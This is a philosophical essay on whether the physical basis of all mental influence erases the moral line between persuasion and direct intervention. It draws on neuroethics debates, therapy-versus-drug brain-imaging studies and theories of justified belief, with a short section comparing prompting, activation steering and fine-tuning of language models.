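# Whether All Influence on Minds Is Physical, and Whether That Removes the Line Between Persuasion and Direct Intervention

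## The argument and the terms it uses

A person can recover from depression by talking to a therapist or by taking a drug. Suppose that two patients believe they are worthless. The first spends sixteen weeks in cognitive behavioural therapy, where a therapist asks her why she believes this and helps her test the belief against what has happened in her life. The second spends those weeks on an antidepressant. By the end, neither of them believes it any more. The Carlat Report's *How do psychotherapy and medication change the brain*, an article for psychiatrists, describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned depressed outpatients to one treatment or the other. After sixteen weeks, 58.3% of the therapy patients and 57.5% of the drug patients had responded.

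Many people would say that the first patient changed her own mind, while a chemical changed the second patient's mind for her. The philosopher Neil Levy calls the attitude behind this the "presumption in favor of traditional means of changing minds" in *The presumption against direct manipulation*, a chapter of his book *Neuroethics* (2007). The argument from physical mediation challenges that attitude. Roughly, the argument is that the only way to change a mind is to change the brain, so the therapist's words changed the first patient's brain just as surely as the drug changed the second's, and no principled line separates the two treatments.

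Most of the writing on this argument belongs to neuroethics, the study of ethical questions that arise from knowing more about the brain and being able to do more to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics* entry, the field drew little attention before a meeting that the Dana Foundation held in 2002. The argument bears on private decisions, such as whether to give a restless child Ritalin or more exercise, and on law. In *Why Means Matter*, Christoph Bublitz argues that the law should forbid nearly all direct interventions into other people's minds without their consent, and should presume that influence through the senses is permissible, above all when it is an exercise of free speech. Such a law has to distinguish direct intervention from influence through the senses, and if the argument is sound, there may be no such distinction to draw.

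### Direct, indirect, physical

A direct intervention is a change someone makes to a mind by acting on the brain physically or chemically, as with a drug, an electrode or surgery. An indirect influence is a change someone makes through what the person perceives, such as speech, books, teaching or surroundings.

The terms "direct" and "indirect" can both mislead. A direct influence can be slow and involve many intermediate steps, as Bublitz points out in a comment on Focquaert and Schermer (2015), *Moral Enhancement*, a paper about whether it matters how people become morally better. The body has to digest a pill, and the drug then has to cross the blood-brain barrier, whereas light on the retina triggers brain activity straight away. An indirect influence can also be harsh or non-rational. John Danaher's *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*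 mentions the Pavlok, a device that gives its wearer electric shocks to improve behaviour. The wearer feels the shock, so on the definitions above the Pavlok is an indirect influence, as is a seminar on ethics.

A principled line is a distinction that rests on a stated feature, sorts cases consistently, and matters for some reason. Sorting treatments by whether they come in a bottle meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the packaging gives no one a reason to treat the cases differently.

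The argument relies on two terms from the philosophy of mind. Physicalism is the view that everything, minds included, either is physical or depends entirely on what is physical. Supervenience means that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. If the first patient believed in January that she was worthless and no longer believes it in May, then, given supervenience, something physical must also differ between the two months. But a physical difference can occur without a mental one, since brain cells die and blood flow shifts all day without changing what anyone thinks. Supervenience is compatible both with the view that a belief is a state of the brain and with the view that it is something further, which the state of the brain determines.

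### The argument in four steps

With those terms in hand, the argument goes as follows.

1. Every mental change is, or requires, a change in the brain.
2. So every influence on a mind acts on a brain.
3. So direct and indirect means of changing a mind do not differ in kind.
4. So the choice between them matters only through their effects.

The dispute is over step 3. Writers on opposite sides accept steps 1 and 2. Bublitz, who defends a legal line between direct and indirect means, writes in his comment that "the first effect of an intervention is a physical process in the brain", and that this holds for talk therapy as much as for drugs or brain stimulation. Focquaert and Schermer, who defend a moral distinction of their own, reply that they completely agree. They add that talk therapy and medication for anxiety, when they work, can change the brain in comparable or even identical ways.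 None of the three thinks this removes the distinction.

Others move from facts about the brain to a moral conclusion much faster. In *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy* (2008), the legal scholar Henry Greely and six co-authors discuss healthy people who take stimulants to study or work better. They observe that drugs may look special because they alter brain function, but so does anything else that improves thinking, including exercise, sleep, instruction and reading. They conclude that the drugs "seem morally equivalent to other, more familiar, enhancements". This seems to cover steps 2 to 4 in a couple of sentences. Yet just before this, they list differences they accept as morally relevant: education takes effort and sleep does not, changing one's diet is invasive in a way that reading is not, and access to the internet is less fairly distributed than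 the chance to exercise. They argue that the effort, invasiveness and unequal distribution of the drugs give no reasonable ground for prohibiting them, which is compatible with thinking that a pill and a lesson differ in morally relevant ways.

Step 4 is also easy to misread, because "effects" is a broad term. In the second stage of the depression trial, patients who had responded to therapy stopped it, and researchers either kept the drug responders on their medication or switched them to a placebo. A year later, 31% of the therapy patients had relapsed, against 47% of those still taking the drug and 76% of those on the placebo. Someone who accepts step 4 can consistently recommend therapy because of these figures, since relapse is an effect, as are side effects. But if all the effects were equal, they could not still prefer therapy because it is conversation.

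### What "do not differ in kind" could mean

Step 3 has at least three readings, and people who defend it do not always tell their readers which one they have in mind.

The claim is false if it means that persuasion and direct intervention do not differ at all, since words arrive through the ear and a pill through the gut. Bublitz remarks that everyone in the debate accepts that different means differ in strength and side effects. Greely nevertheless comes close to saying there is no difference in a passage about criminal justice that Focquaert and Schermer quote. Greely sees "no qualitative difference" between changing a criminal's brain directly, through drugs, surgery, deep brain stimulation (electrodes implanted in the brain) or vaccines, and changing it indirectly, through punishment, rehabilitation, cognitive therapy or the conditions of parole. His statement applies only if the direct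 methods are proven safe and effective and both sorts of method serve similar ends. It still puts a prison sentence and a brain operation in one category, and an opponent can just as easily conclude from this that prisons deserve more worry as that brain operations deserve less.

A milder reading is that direct and indirect means differ only in degree. Focquaert and Schermer accept such a scale, ranking treatments by how much psychological effort the person has to contribute. Cognitive behavioural therapy is towards one end, deep brain stimulation is towards the other, and drugs are in between. They also think that a treatment's place on the scale matters morally, which is consistent with a difference only in degree. The difference between one glass of wine and a whole bottle is also one of degree, but it matters a good deal to someone about to drive.

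Finally, step 3 could mean that there is no difference that matters morally. On this reading, which is the one step 4 needs, the two groups may differ in any way that carries no moral weight of its own. Levy defended it in a seminar at Oxford, *Cognitive Enhancement* (2016), where he argued that the means of intervening in a mind are "irrelevant" to the moral status of the intervention, and that what counts is how it affects the agent. He also claimed that, now and for the foreseeable future, indirect influences threaten people's autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct interventions do, so the distinction is not useful even as a rule of thumb. Bublitz accepts all the metaphysics but takes the opposing view. He argues that the law should adopt a "normative—not ontological—dualism", with different rules for the two groups even though both are physical.

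These readings have to be assessed separately. If two treatments were alike in every respect, they would also be morally alike, because there would be no difference between them that could justify a moral one. But nobody can accept that reading literally. A defender of the argument therefore needs another way to get from a shared physical basis to the absence of any moral difference, and steps 1 and 2 do not provide one.

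### Parity as a burden of proof

Levy was more cautious in 2007 than in 2016. His parity principle, as Focquaert and Schermer quote it, is that people ought to treat internal and external interventions on a par "unless we can identify ethically relevant differences" between them. This puts the burden of argument on those who claim a difference, but does not rule out finding one. Levy allows in his preface that particular uses of the new technologies raise unprecedented problems, even if the technologies as a class do not. Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, sets out two more exact versions from the same book. In the weak version, altering the external things a person thinks with is ethically on a par with altering her brain only to the extent that the reasons for concern about the brain carry over. The strong version drops that condition and appeals instead to the extended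 mind, the theory that a notebook or a phone can literally be part of someone's mind. Heinrichs objects that the strong version needs an unstated premise that everything which contributes to the workings of a mind has the same moral value. This route to parity also differs from the argument from physical mediation, because it starts from the idea that minds extend beyond the skull, whereas step 1 ties every mental change to the brain. If a notebook is part of a man's memory, a stranger who rewrites an entry alters the man's mind before he reads it, without any change in his brain.

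Those who reply to the argument usually propose a line and try to show that it is principled. Bublitz separates influences that reach people through the outward senses from those that don't, partly because people have more control over the former. Focquaert and Schermer base the line on the person's active part in the change. Thomas Douglas (2026), in *Protecting Minds*, bases it on whether the process is reasons-sensitive, meaning that its result would have been different if the reasons bearing on it had been different.

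A line between persuasion and direct intervention does not have to favour persuasion, either. Danaher agrees with Levy's critics that changing the brain differs in morally important ways from changing its surroundings, though he calls these differences in fact and not in principle. But he uses them to challenge the usual presumption in favour of traditional means. He expects that a drug that heightened legislators' moral emotions would help them appreciate what was at stake in a debate, while an app that told them what to do would leave them following advice they did not understand. Even if he is wrong about that, his example shows that the presumption combines two separate questions, whether there is a line and which side of it is better.

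### The same argument about language models

People also apply the argument to language models, with the model's behaviour taking the place of a mind. A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers it computes, layer by layer, from its weights and the text it receives. A prompt is the text given to the model before it answers. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples or instructions in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. For example, given three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a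 capable model will supply the French. Activation steering changes the model's behaviour by adding a chosen vector, which is a list of numbers, to its activations while it runs. An engineer replaces the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the vector and the number α sets the strength, and the computation continues from there.

The two patients have a counterpart in language models. An engineer who wants more cheerful answers can ask for them in the prompt, or can leave the prompt alone and add a vector that pushes the activations towards cheerful text. Prompting looks like indirect influence, while steering and fine-tuning look like direct intervention. By the same argument, though, a model cannot give different probabilities unless its weights or activations differ, so a prompt, like a steering vector, works by changing numbers inside the model. Prompting would then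 not differ in kind from steering or fine-tuning, and the choice among them would matter only through what the model goes on to do. Some researchers add that in-context learning can be written mathematically as a change of weights, which would bring prompting even closer to fine-tuning.

The opening steps are better supported for models than for people. The claim that every change of mind involves a change in the brain needs evidence and some philosophy. A change in a model's probabilities involves a change in its numbers by construction, and an engineer with access to the model can record every number. This does not strengthen the inference to step 3, which is the same for models as for people and has the same three readings.

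In one respect, though, language models are a harder case for anyone who wants to deny any line between kinds of influence. A conversation that someone remembers has changed the connections between her neurons, so talk and surgery both alter the lasting structure of a brain. A prompt changes a model's activations but leaves its weights unchanged. Language models therefore have a sharp boundary between influences that change the weights and those that change only the activations, and brains do not obviously have an equivalent. This boundary does not separate direct from indirect influence, however, because activation steering also leaves the weights unchanged.

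## Why every change of mind is also a change of brain

Step 1, that every mental change is or requires a change in the brain, depends on a view about what minds are. Step 2, that every influence on a mind acts on a brain, is more secure because it mostly holds even if that view is wrong.

### What theories of mind imply

Step 1 is worded "is, or requires" because physicalists disagree about how mental states relate to brain states. Identity theorists, such as U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart in the 1950s, hold that mental states are brain states, in the way that lightning is an electrical discharge. On this view, when the first patient stops believing that she is worthless, that event is a change in her brain, so step 1 follows directly.

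Functionalists, following Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s, hold that a state is a belief because of the job it does. On this view, the patient's belief that she is worthless is whatever state in her arises from criticism and failure, combines with her other beliefs and leads her to turn down invitations. In humans the brain does this job, though something else might do it in another creature. Similarly, a mousetrap can be made of wood or steel, but nobody can stop a particular trap from working without altering its mechanism. A functionalist therefore expects the patient to lose her belief only if something changes in her brain.

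Non-reductive physicalists, the best known being Donald Davidson, deny that mental properties are physical properties but accept that the mental supervenes on the physical. Supervenience is enough for step 1, even if neuroscientists could never state a general rule linking beliefs to brain states. Critics ask whether the mental can cause anything on this view, but that objection concerns whether reasons are causes, not step 1.

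Step 1 needs one qualification, because some descriptions of a mind are partly about the world outside it. Suppose a woman knows that her husband is at home, and then he leaves without her noticing. She no longer knows that he is at home, yet nothing in her brain has changed. Step 1 is therefore true of her confidence that he is at home, but not of her knowledge. This exception doesn't separate persuasion from drugs, because both act on what is in her head.

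Substance dualists reject step 1. *Mind-Brain Dualism in Psychiatry* (Glannon, 2020) defines substance dualism as the theory that the brain and the mind are distinct substances, one material and the other immaterial. Most dualists, from Descartes onwards, have added that the two substances affect each other. If substance dualism is true, a mind might change its opinion without any change in the brain.

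Even so, these dualists have to grant most of step 2. A therapist's words are vibrations in the air that move the patient's eardrums, leading to nerve signals that travel to her brain. Only then could an immaterial mind learn what the therapist said. Unless telepathy is possible, one person can reach another's mind only through her brain. And if the patient later tells a friend that she no longer thinks she is worthless, her mind must already have changed her brain, because her brain controls her speech. So on the dualist's account, therapy begins with an effect on the brain, and every result that anyone else can observe involves another effect on the brain. Only what happens between these effects could belong to the mind alone. A patient taking an antidepressant could also go through such a stage, when she reflects on why her mornings have become easier.

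### Whether therapy reaches the mind first

In their 2015 paper, Focquaert and Schermer warned that changing the mind inevitably changes the brain, and vice versa. They still distinguished interventions by which of the two they influence directly. Talk therapy, they wrote, directly influences mental states and so indirectly influences the brain states underlying them, whereas deep brain stimulation directly influences brain states and so indirectly influences the mental states that result. They put neurofeedback in between because it seemed to target mind and brain together. In neurofeedback, a person watches a display of her own brain activity and tries out different thoughts until the display shows the pattern she wants.

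Bublitz objected that this picture makes sense only if mind and brain can change independently. Every mental state has a neural correlate, a brain state that goes with it, and nothing can change the mental state first and its correlate afterwards. He also considered whether the two groups might differ in their aims, but replied that only people have aims and that the same aim can be described in mental or physical terms. A doctor who prescribes a drug to raise serotonin levels is ultimately trying to relieve depression. A therapist treating trauma can be said to work on a memory or on its engram, the physical trace that stores it.

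In their reply, Focquaert and Schermer stopped distinguishing interventions by whether they mainly target the mind or the brain, a question they called "ontologically meaningless". They agreed that aims do not distinguish them either, since someone who takes a drug for anxiety and someone who enters therapy for it both want to be less anxious. They said they had meant to distinguish interventions by the process that brings about the change.

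Bublitz is right about this, though his objection combines a point about time with a point about dependence. The first is that activity in the patient's auditory system precedes her understanding of the therapist's question, so therapy starts with a brain process just as stimulation does. The second is that when her belief changes, its neural basis changes with it, so neither comes first. Both points count against the idea that therapy reaches the mind before the brain.

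Neither point shows that the steps in between are alike. In therapy, a patient reaches a new belief partly by hearing a question, understanding it and looking for an honest answer. A current from an electrode might lift someone's mood without that person understanding anything. Bublitz leaves room for this difference when he writes that "somewhere along the process, mental and conscious phenomena may come in". A physicalist can describe it without supposing that any of those phenomena happen outside the brain.

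### Learning and synapses

The philosophical case for step 1 leaves open what changes in the brain when a person learns something. The classic evidence on that comes from Eric Kandel, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2000 for work on the sea slug *Aplysia*. The slug withdraws its gill when something touches its siphon, a small spout nearby, and it does so more strongly after a shock to the tail. A single shock strengthens the response for minutes by making the sensory neurons release more of their chemical signal onto the neurons that move the gill. Repeated shocks over several days can strengthen it for weeks, and the sensory neurons grow new connections. Craig Bailey and Mary Chen, who worked with Kandel, counted roughly twice as many connection sites on the sensory neurons of trained slugs as on those of untrained ones.

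Experience alone altered the anatomy of these slugs' nervous systems, without drugs or surgery. In a 1998 essay, *A New Intellectual Framework for Psychiatry*, Kandel argued that if talking to a therapist produces a lasting change in someone's behaviour, it presumably does so through learning, by altering which genes her neurons express and how strongly the neurons connect. Extending the finding from a slug's reflex to a person's beliefs is reasonable, since lasting learning has to leave a trace somewhere, but it made people want to look at patients' brains directly.

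### Brain scans before and after treatment

Lewis Baxter and colleagues published the best-known early comparison in 1992. They studied people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who have intrusive thoughts and feel driven to repeat actions such as washing or checking. Nine patients took the antidepressant fluoxetine and nine had behaviour therapy. The researchers scanned them before treatment and after ten weeks of it, using positron emission tomography (PET) to see how much glucose each part of the brain was using, a rough measure of its activity. Activity in the right caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain, fell in patients who improved with either treatment but not in those who failed to improve. Activity in the right anterior cingulate fell only in the drug group.

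Another small study of the disorder, *Brain serotonin synthesis capacity in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2018), supports the same conclusion. Researchers randomly assigned sixteen patients to twelve weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy or sertraline, a drug that acts on serotonin. Among patients who responded at least partly, the capacity to make serotonin rose throughout the brain. The researchers linked this rise to patients getting better, whichever treatment they had received.

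A study of depression gave a different result. In *Modulation of Cortical-Limbic Pathways in Major Depression*, Goldapple, Segal and colleagues (2004) used PET to scan depressed patients before and after fifteen to twenty sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. They compared the fourteen patients who finished, out of seventeen, with thirteen from an earlier study who had responded to six weeks of the antidepressant paroxetine. Both groups ended with similarly low depression scores, about 6.7 and 6.0 on a scale where the therapy patients had started at 20.

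The patients' brains had changed in largely different ways after therapy and after paroxetine. Activity fell in one part of the lower frontal cortex in both groups. After therapy, it rose in the hippocampus, which is important for memory, and fell in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which people use to hold things in mind. After paroxetine, both changes went the other way. Some other regions changed in only one group. Goldapple and colleagues took this as tentative support for the idea that therapy works from the top down, starting with attention and thinking, while drugs work from the bottom up. But the comparison is weak because the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to treatments, the paroxetine group was all male while most of the therapy patients were women, and therapy took about twenty-six weeks, compared with six for the drug.

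Chance can easily distort the results of single studies this small, so later researchers pooled them. In *Neural effects of antidepressant medication and psychological treatments*, Nord, Barrett and colleagues (2021) combined seventeen studies of psychotherapy and twenty-four of antidepressants, with 619 patients who had depression, anxiety or related disorders. They tested whether the brain changes reported in separate studies clustered in the same places more than chance would predict. The changes in the drug studies clustered in the amygdala, a region involved in emotional reactions, and those in the therapy studies clustered in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. The researchers found no overlap between the two, even when they relaxed the statistical threshold.

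Both regions nevertheless belong to the network that becomes active when people have feelings, which Nord and colleagues mapped from another 216 experiments. They suggest that therapy may change how people attend to their feelings while drugs change how the feelings arise. But scans were typically fifty-six days apart for drugs and eighty-four for therapy, and the analysis included patients whether or not they had got better. Nord and colleagues also cite a trial that randomly assigned fifty-five people with anxiety or depression to drugs or therapy and found only changes common to both treatments.

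Other pooled results are less clear-cut. *Neural Correlates of Outcome of the Psychotherapy Compared to Antidepressant Therapy*, a 2017 meta-analysis of 546 patients with anxiety or depression, found that psychotherapy and antidepressants both reduced activity in several of the same places, including the anterior cingulate and the right insula, which is involved in sensing the state of one's own body. Other changes differed between the treatments. Psychotherapy also reduced activity in the right amygdala, part of the region that Nord and colleagues associate with drugs.

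The newest meta-analysis, *Prefrontal-limbic circuit modulation in anxiety disorders* (Qiu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), covers 27 studies and 561 patients with anxiety disorders. Activity fell in parts of the frontal cortex and in the caudate after therapy, and in one small area close to the amygdala after drugs. This resembles what Nord and colleagues found, but only seven of the 27 studies tested drugs, and Qiu and colleagues judged the numbers too uneven to compare the treatments formally. They also used a lenient statistical threshold and call their results exploratory. The shorter list of regions for drugs does not by itself show that the treatments differ, since seven small studies could easily miss a change that twenty-one would detect.

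More recent work on obsessive-compulsive disorder also complicates Baxter's result. In *Pharmacological and Psychological Treatment Have Common and Specific Effects on Brain Activity*, van der Straten, Bruin and colleagues (2024) treated thirty-four patients for sixteen weeks with either cognitive behavioural therapy or drugs that act on serotonin. The researchers scanned the patients while they looked at frightened and angry faces, tried to stop themselves pressing a button, and viewed pictures chosen to provoke their symptoms. Compared with healthy volunteers, patients in both groups had less activity in the right insula after treatment when they saw the provoking pictures. Otherwise, activity tended to rise after therapy and fall after drugs. One area where it rose after therapy ran from the left insula into the caudate. Baxter had found that caudate activity fell with both treatments,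 though on the right side and in patients who were resting.

van der Straten and colleagues had meant to randomise, but most of the early patients refused, so patients' preferences and their psychiatrists' advice decided who got what. Therapy also worked much better, with 76% of patients responding against 24% on drugs. The researchers adjusted for symptoms, but with seventeen people in each group an adjustment of that kind can only do so much.

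The evidence suggests that talk therapy and medication produce some of the same brain changes and many different ones. It is hard to say how many of the differences will survive a large randomised trial. The two randomised studies described here are small, and both emphasise what the treatments had in common. Focquaert and Schermer probably conceded more than the evidence required when they granted that successful talk therapy and medication can leave the same changes in the brain.

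### Why different changes do not refute the premise

If therapy changes the frontal cortex and drugs change the amygdala, that does not cast doubt on step 1 or show that scientists have found the line between the two treatments.

Step 1 requires some change in the brain for every change of mind, but not the same change each time. The two patients who no longer believe that they are worthless differ in other ways. The first has memories of sixteen weeks of conversations and the skill of checking a gloomy thought against the facts, and the second has neither. Given supervenience, those mental differences require physical ones, so anyone who accepts step 1 should expect the scans to differ. Even if two people were mentally alike in every respect, a functionalist would allow that their brains might do the same job in different ways.

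A mental change without a physical change would refute step 1, but a brain scan cannot show that no physical change occurred. Each point in Goldapple's images represented eight cubic millimetres of brain, and the processing then blurred neighbouring points together. A patient could form thousands of new connections within that space without changing the image. For the same reason, scans cannot prove step 1. They show that groups of patients who improved after talking to someone also had changes in their brains, as we would expect if either step 1 or interactionist dualism were true. Choosing between those two views takes philosophical argument and the long record of injuries, drugs and diseases that alter minds by altering brains.

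If treatments change different parts of the brain, people could use location to draw the line between persuasion and direct intervention, but they would still need a reason to care about that line. Nobody thinks a change in the amygdala is morally worse than one in the prefrontal cortex simply because of where it is. If location matters, it must be because of what goes on there, such as whether the patient is attending to her feelings and thinking about them, and a brain scan is only evidence of that.

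### Neurodualism

Many people do not accept step 1, or accept it only partly. In 2021 Jussi Valtonen, Woo-kyoung Ahn and Andrei Cimpian published five studies of what people believe about minds and brains. They proposed that people hear from scientists that the brain produces the mind, but fit this into an older belief that the two are separate but interact. The result is a belief that brains affect minds more than minds affect brains, which they named neurodualism.

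*Causal asymmetry in intuitive theories of minds and brains* (Valtonen, Cimpian and Ahn, 2019), the registered plan for the study of therapists, includes questions about how often a change in someone's brain comes with a change in her mind, and how often a change in her mind comes with a change in her brain. In another pair of questions, participants imagine that future scientists could alter exactly 25% of a person's brain, or exactly 25% of her mind, and estimate the effect on the other. Participants also read about characters with depression or anxiety who have spent twelve months either seeing a therapist or taking drugs, and rate from 0 to 100 how much the treatment has changed each character's mental processes and brain processes.

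Four of the studies tested laypeople, who gave the lopsided answers the researchers expected. According to *How the Mind-Brain Problem Influences our View of Therapy and Psychiatry*, a summary on Mad in America, a site critical of psychiatry, laypeople thought mental events came with brain events only about half the time. The fifth study tested licensed psychotherapists, and Valtonen and colleagues had planned to recruit about 170 of them. The therapists showed the same pattern on two of the three tasks. They credited therapy with more power to change both mind and brain than laypeople did.

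Some of these questions are odd, since it's unclear what 25% of a mind would be. But if supervenience is true, the question about how often minds and brains change together has a definite answer, and it is the reverse of the one people gave. Brains can change without any change of mind, but not the other way round. A consistent physicalist would therefore also give unequal answers, but with the larger number for how often a change of mind comes with a change of brain.

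### Whether the distinction is a leftover of dualism

Defenders of the argument from physical mediation might use these findings to argue that people distinguish therapy from drugs only because they imagine that therapy works on a mind separate from the brain. If so, people who give up dualism should also give up the distinction. Bublitz's complaint about "vague dualistic intuitions" can sound like this argument, but he was criticizing one way of describing the distinction and went on to defend another.

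A belief can come from a mistake and still be true. For centuries people blamed malaria on bad air from swamps, which is where the name comes from. Swamps were in fact dangerous, but because the mosquitoes that spread malaria breed in them. The failure of the bad-air theory therefore didn't show that swamps were safe. In the same way, people may have drawn the line between persuasion and direct intervention in a sensible place and explained it badly.

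Showing that a belief has a bad origin still accomplishes something. If dualism was someone's only reason for treating a pill and a conversation differently, then once she gives it up, she ought to look for another reason or change her mind. Under Levy's parity principle, she is already in roughly that position.

It is also doubtful that the distinction comes from dualism. The neurodualism questions were about how much minds and brains change, not about which treatments are wrong or need more safeguards. Someone could answer them all like a dualist and still think drugs and therapy are morally equivalent. If dualism turned people against direct means, one might expect dualistic patients to avoid drugs. Glannon discussed the risk that they would neglect effective biological treatments, but Schleim (2020), in *To Overcome Psychiatric Patients' Mind–Brain Dualism, Reifying the Mind Won't Help*,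 replied that patients in general do not seem to avoid such treatments.

Dualism does not separate persuasion from direct intervention either. On Descartes's account, words and drugs both reach the mind through the brain, so a careful dualist has as much reason as a physicalist to deny that therapy affects the mind before the brain. Bublitz, Focquaert and Schermer all reject dualism and still distinguish between kinds of means for changing minds. A sceptic could answer that they are finding new reasons for an attitude they already had. That may be true, but we can only tell whether the new reasons are good by examining them.

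The argument from physical mediation may also owe some of its appeal to implicit dualism. *Are You a Closet Dualist?*, a 2025 paper, reviews evidence that laypeople find explanations that mention the brain more satisfying than psychological ones, even when the brain explanations are plainly circular, and that this bias is linked to dualism. It also describes research in which educated adults thought a person's depression more likely to be innate and unchangeable if it showed up in the brain than if it showed up on a behavioural test. If someone half believes that conversation doesn't affect the brain, hearing that therapy "changes the brain" can make therapy sound surprisingly like surgery. A physicalist would already expect therapy to change the brain, because it could not change the patient's mind otherwise.

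## Whether a shared physical basis removes differences in kind

If talking to a therapist and taking an antidepressant both change the brain, the two treatments have something in common. Step 3 is the stronger claim that they do not differ in kind. It does not follow from step 2 without another premise, because things can share an important feature and still differ in kind. A whale and a herring both live in the sea, for example, but the whale is a mammal and the herring is a fish.

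### The hidden premise

The missing premise can't be that things with a physical basis never differ in kind, because physicalists who accepted it would have to conclude that there is only one kind of thing.

A more promising candidate concerns the chain of events that leads to a change of mind. A therapist's question and a pill start different chains, but both end with the same general sort of event, a change in the connections between the patient's neurons. To reach step 3 from there, a defender of the argument has to assume that a difference between two influences is principled only if it appears in a bare physical description of that final event. Such a description mentions cells, chemicals and electrical charges, but not where the event came from or what it meant to anyone.

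People rarely state this premise, but they need something like it whenever they argue that a drug is no different from a lesson because both alter the brain. Greely and his co-authors don't need it to answer people who object to the drugs only because they alter brain function, but their answer doesn't rebut other objections.

Computers offer a test of the premise, because every change in what a computer does is an electrical change. Someone can delete a file by typing a command or destroy it by holding a heat gun to the storage chip until the charges leak away. Both methods move charges on the chip. With the command, however, the operating system checks whether she has permission and then removes the file she named, so a different name would have removed a different file. The heat ruins whatever is nearest, regardless of which file she wanted to delete or whether she had permission.

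The difference between the command and the heat gun is entirely physical. An engineer could describe it by tracing the currents from the keyboard through the processor, but she would have to trace the whole route, because the last few charges to move look much the same in both cases. The two physical routes would differ even if, as some philosophers would argue, only the charges cause anything and the command itself does not (the problem of causal exclusion).

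Two deaths can have the same immediate physical cause and still differ in kind. When someone's kidneys fail in old age, potassium can build up in her blood until her heart stops. A poisoner can stop a heart in the same way by injecting potassium chloride. The first death is natural and the second is murder. American death certificates record the cause of death separately from the manner of death, and a doctor who can fill in the cause may have to leave the manner to a coroner.

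These parallels show that the hidden premise is false, but they don't show that persuasion differs from medication in the way murder differs from kidney failure. Only murder involves an intent to kill, whereas a therapist who persuades and a psychiatrist who prescribes medication both intend to help.

Even if the premise were true, it would not establish step 3 unless the last links were also physically alike, and the brain scans suggest that they often are not. A defender who dismisses a difference in brain region as morally unimportant is judging which physical differences matter, and a physical description cannot settle that.

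She could also make the weaker claim that a principled difference must appear somewhere in the full physical process, from the therapist's mouth to the patient's neurons. Physicalists should agree with that. But therapy and medication obviously differ somewhere in that process, so the weaker claim does not lead to step 3.

### When the results are the same

Some people find the argument most convincing when it starts from results. Suppose therapy and a drug leave two patients in the same state. How could one treatment have been worse than the other?

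If the drug patient's brain ended up exactly like the therapy patient's, she would seem to remember sixteen weeks of conversations with a therapist she had never met. Her memories would be an illusion, even though the therapy patient, with an identical brain, would really be remembering. That case is strange, so it is more useful to suppose that the patients are alike only in what the treatment was meant to change, and that neither now believes she is worthless.

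Identical results can still differ in standing because of how they came about, and the simplest examples involve property. In a guide to the philosopher Robert Nozick, Essential Scholars (2023) describes a man called Smith who steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones. Jones isn't entitled to the car, but he would have been if Smith had owned it. The car would be the same in both cases, and so would the last step, when Smith hands Jones the keys.

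Nozick argued in 1974 that justice in property is historical in general, meaning that whether someone is entitled to a thing depends on how she came to have it. He opposed what he called end-state principles, which judge a distribution by who ends up with how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates his complaint with three people whose incomes are 4, 22 and 13 under one arrangement and 20, 8 and 8 under another. In the first, the person with 4 is the slave of the person with 22, and the person with 13 is the overseer. In the second, the slave has been freed. The first has the larger total, but nobody could sensibly choose between the arrangements from the numbers alone. Slavery is partly a fact about the present, though, so the stolen car is a clearer example of history alone making a difference.

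Beliefs can also differ in how they were formed. Suppose two jurors believe a defendant is guilty, and he is. One followed the evidence and the other guessed from his face. Both are right, but only the first knows it. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, explains such differences by reliability. Roughly, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, as good reasoning and ordinary perception do and guesswork does not. Goldman contrasts this historical theory with what he calls, borrowing from Nozick, "Current Time-Slice" theories, on which whether a belief is justified depends only on what is true of the believer at that moment.

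One of Goldman's examples is a direct intervention. He imagines a brain state, B, such that anyone in state B believes that he is in state B. A surgeon operating on a man's brain puts him into state B, and the man suddenly believes that he is in it. His belief is true and could not have been false, but Goldman denies that it is justified, because of how it came about.

*About Time (and Place and Memory)* describes someone who formed a belief on good evidence and has since forgotten the evidence. On a historical theory, her belief can still be justified. If a surgeon had implanted the same belief in her neighbour yesterday, both might be unable to defend it, but only she would be justified in holding it.

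Goldman also considers whether only the final phase of the process has to be sound. A man might reason impeccably from beliefs that he had no good grounds for. Goldman grants that in one sense this man did as well as anyone could expect, but argues that knowledge requires every earlier phase to be sound too. If he is right, it is a mistake to look only at the final phase when judging whether someone has knowledge, just as it is when judging murder.

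### Which part of the history matters

A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that history matters in some cases but not in many others. People don't care, for example, whether a loaf of bread was baked in a gas or an electric oven. The defender can ask why we should think therapy and medication differ the way a gift and a theft do, when they might differ only the way the two ovens do.

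This is a good reply, because the features that explain the examples do not separate persuasion from direct intervention. Stealing Brown's car is wrong because he never agreed to part with it, but consent does not draw the line here, since patients often choose their antidepressants and children have little choice about going to school. Reliability does not draw it either. Propaganda arrives through the eyes and ears and is a poor guide to the truth. Greely and his co-authors mention doctors on night call who take the drug modafinil to stay awake, and an alert doctor probably reads a chart more reliably than a drowsy one.

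Reliability may not even be enough for knowledge. In 1990 Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature. He doesn't know that the device is there or why these thoughts occur to him. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, however reliable the device is. If he is right, someone who says that the history of a belief matters still has to work out which part of that history matters.

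According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick similarly never spelled out which ways of acquiring something make a person its owner, or why. G. A. Cohen tried to exploit this gap with an example in which a rolling pin accidentally rolls downhill into the kitchen of a neighbour, who mistakes it for one he had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but it would be absurd to conclude that the pin is now his. The encyclopedia argues that Nozick was not committed to this conclusion, but grants that the example shows how little he said about what does transfer ownership.

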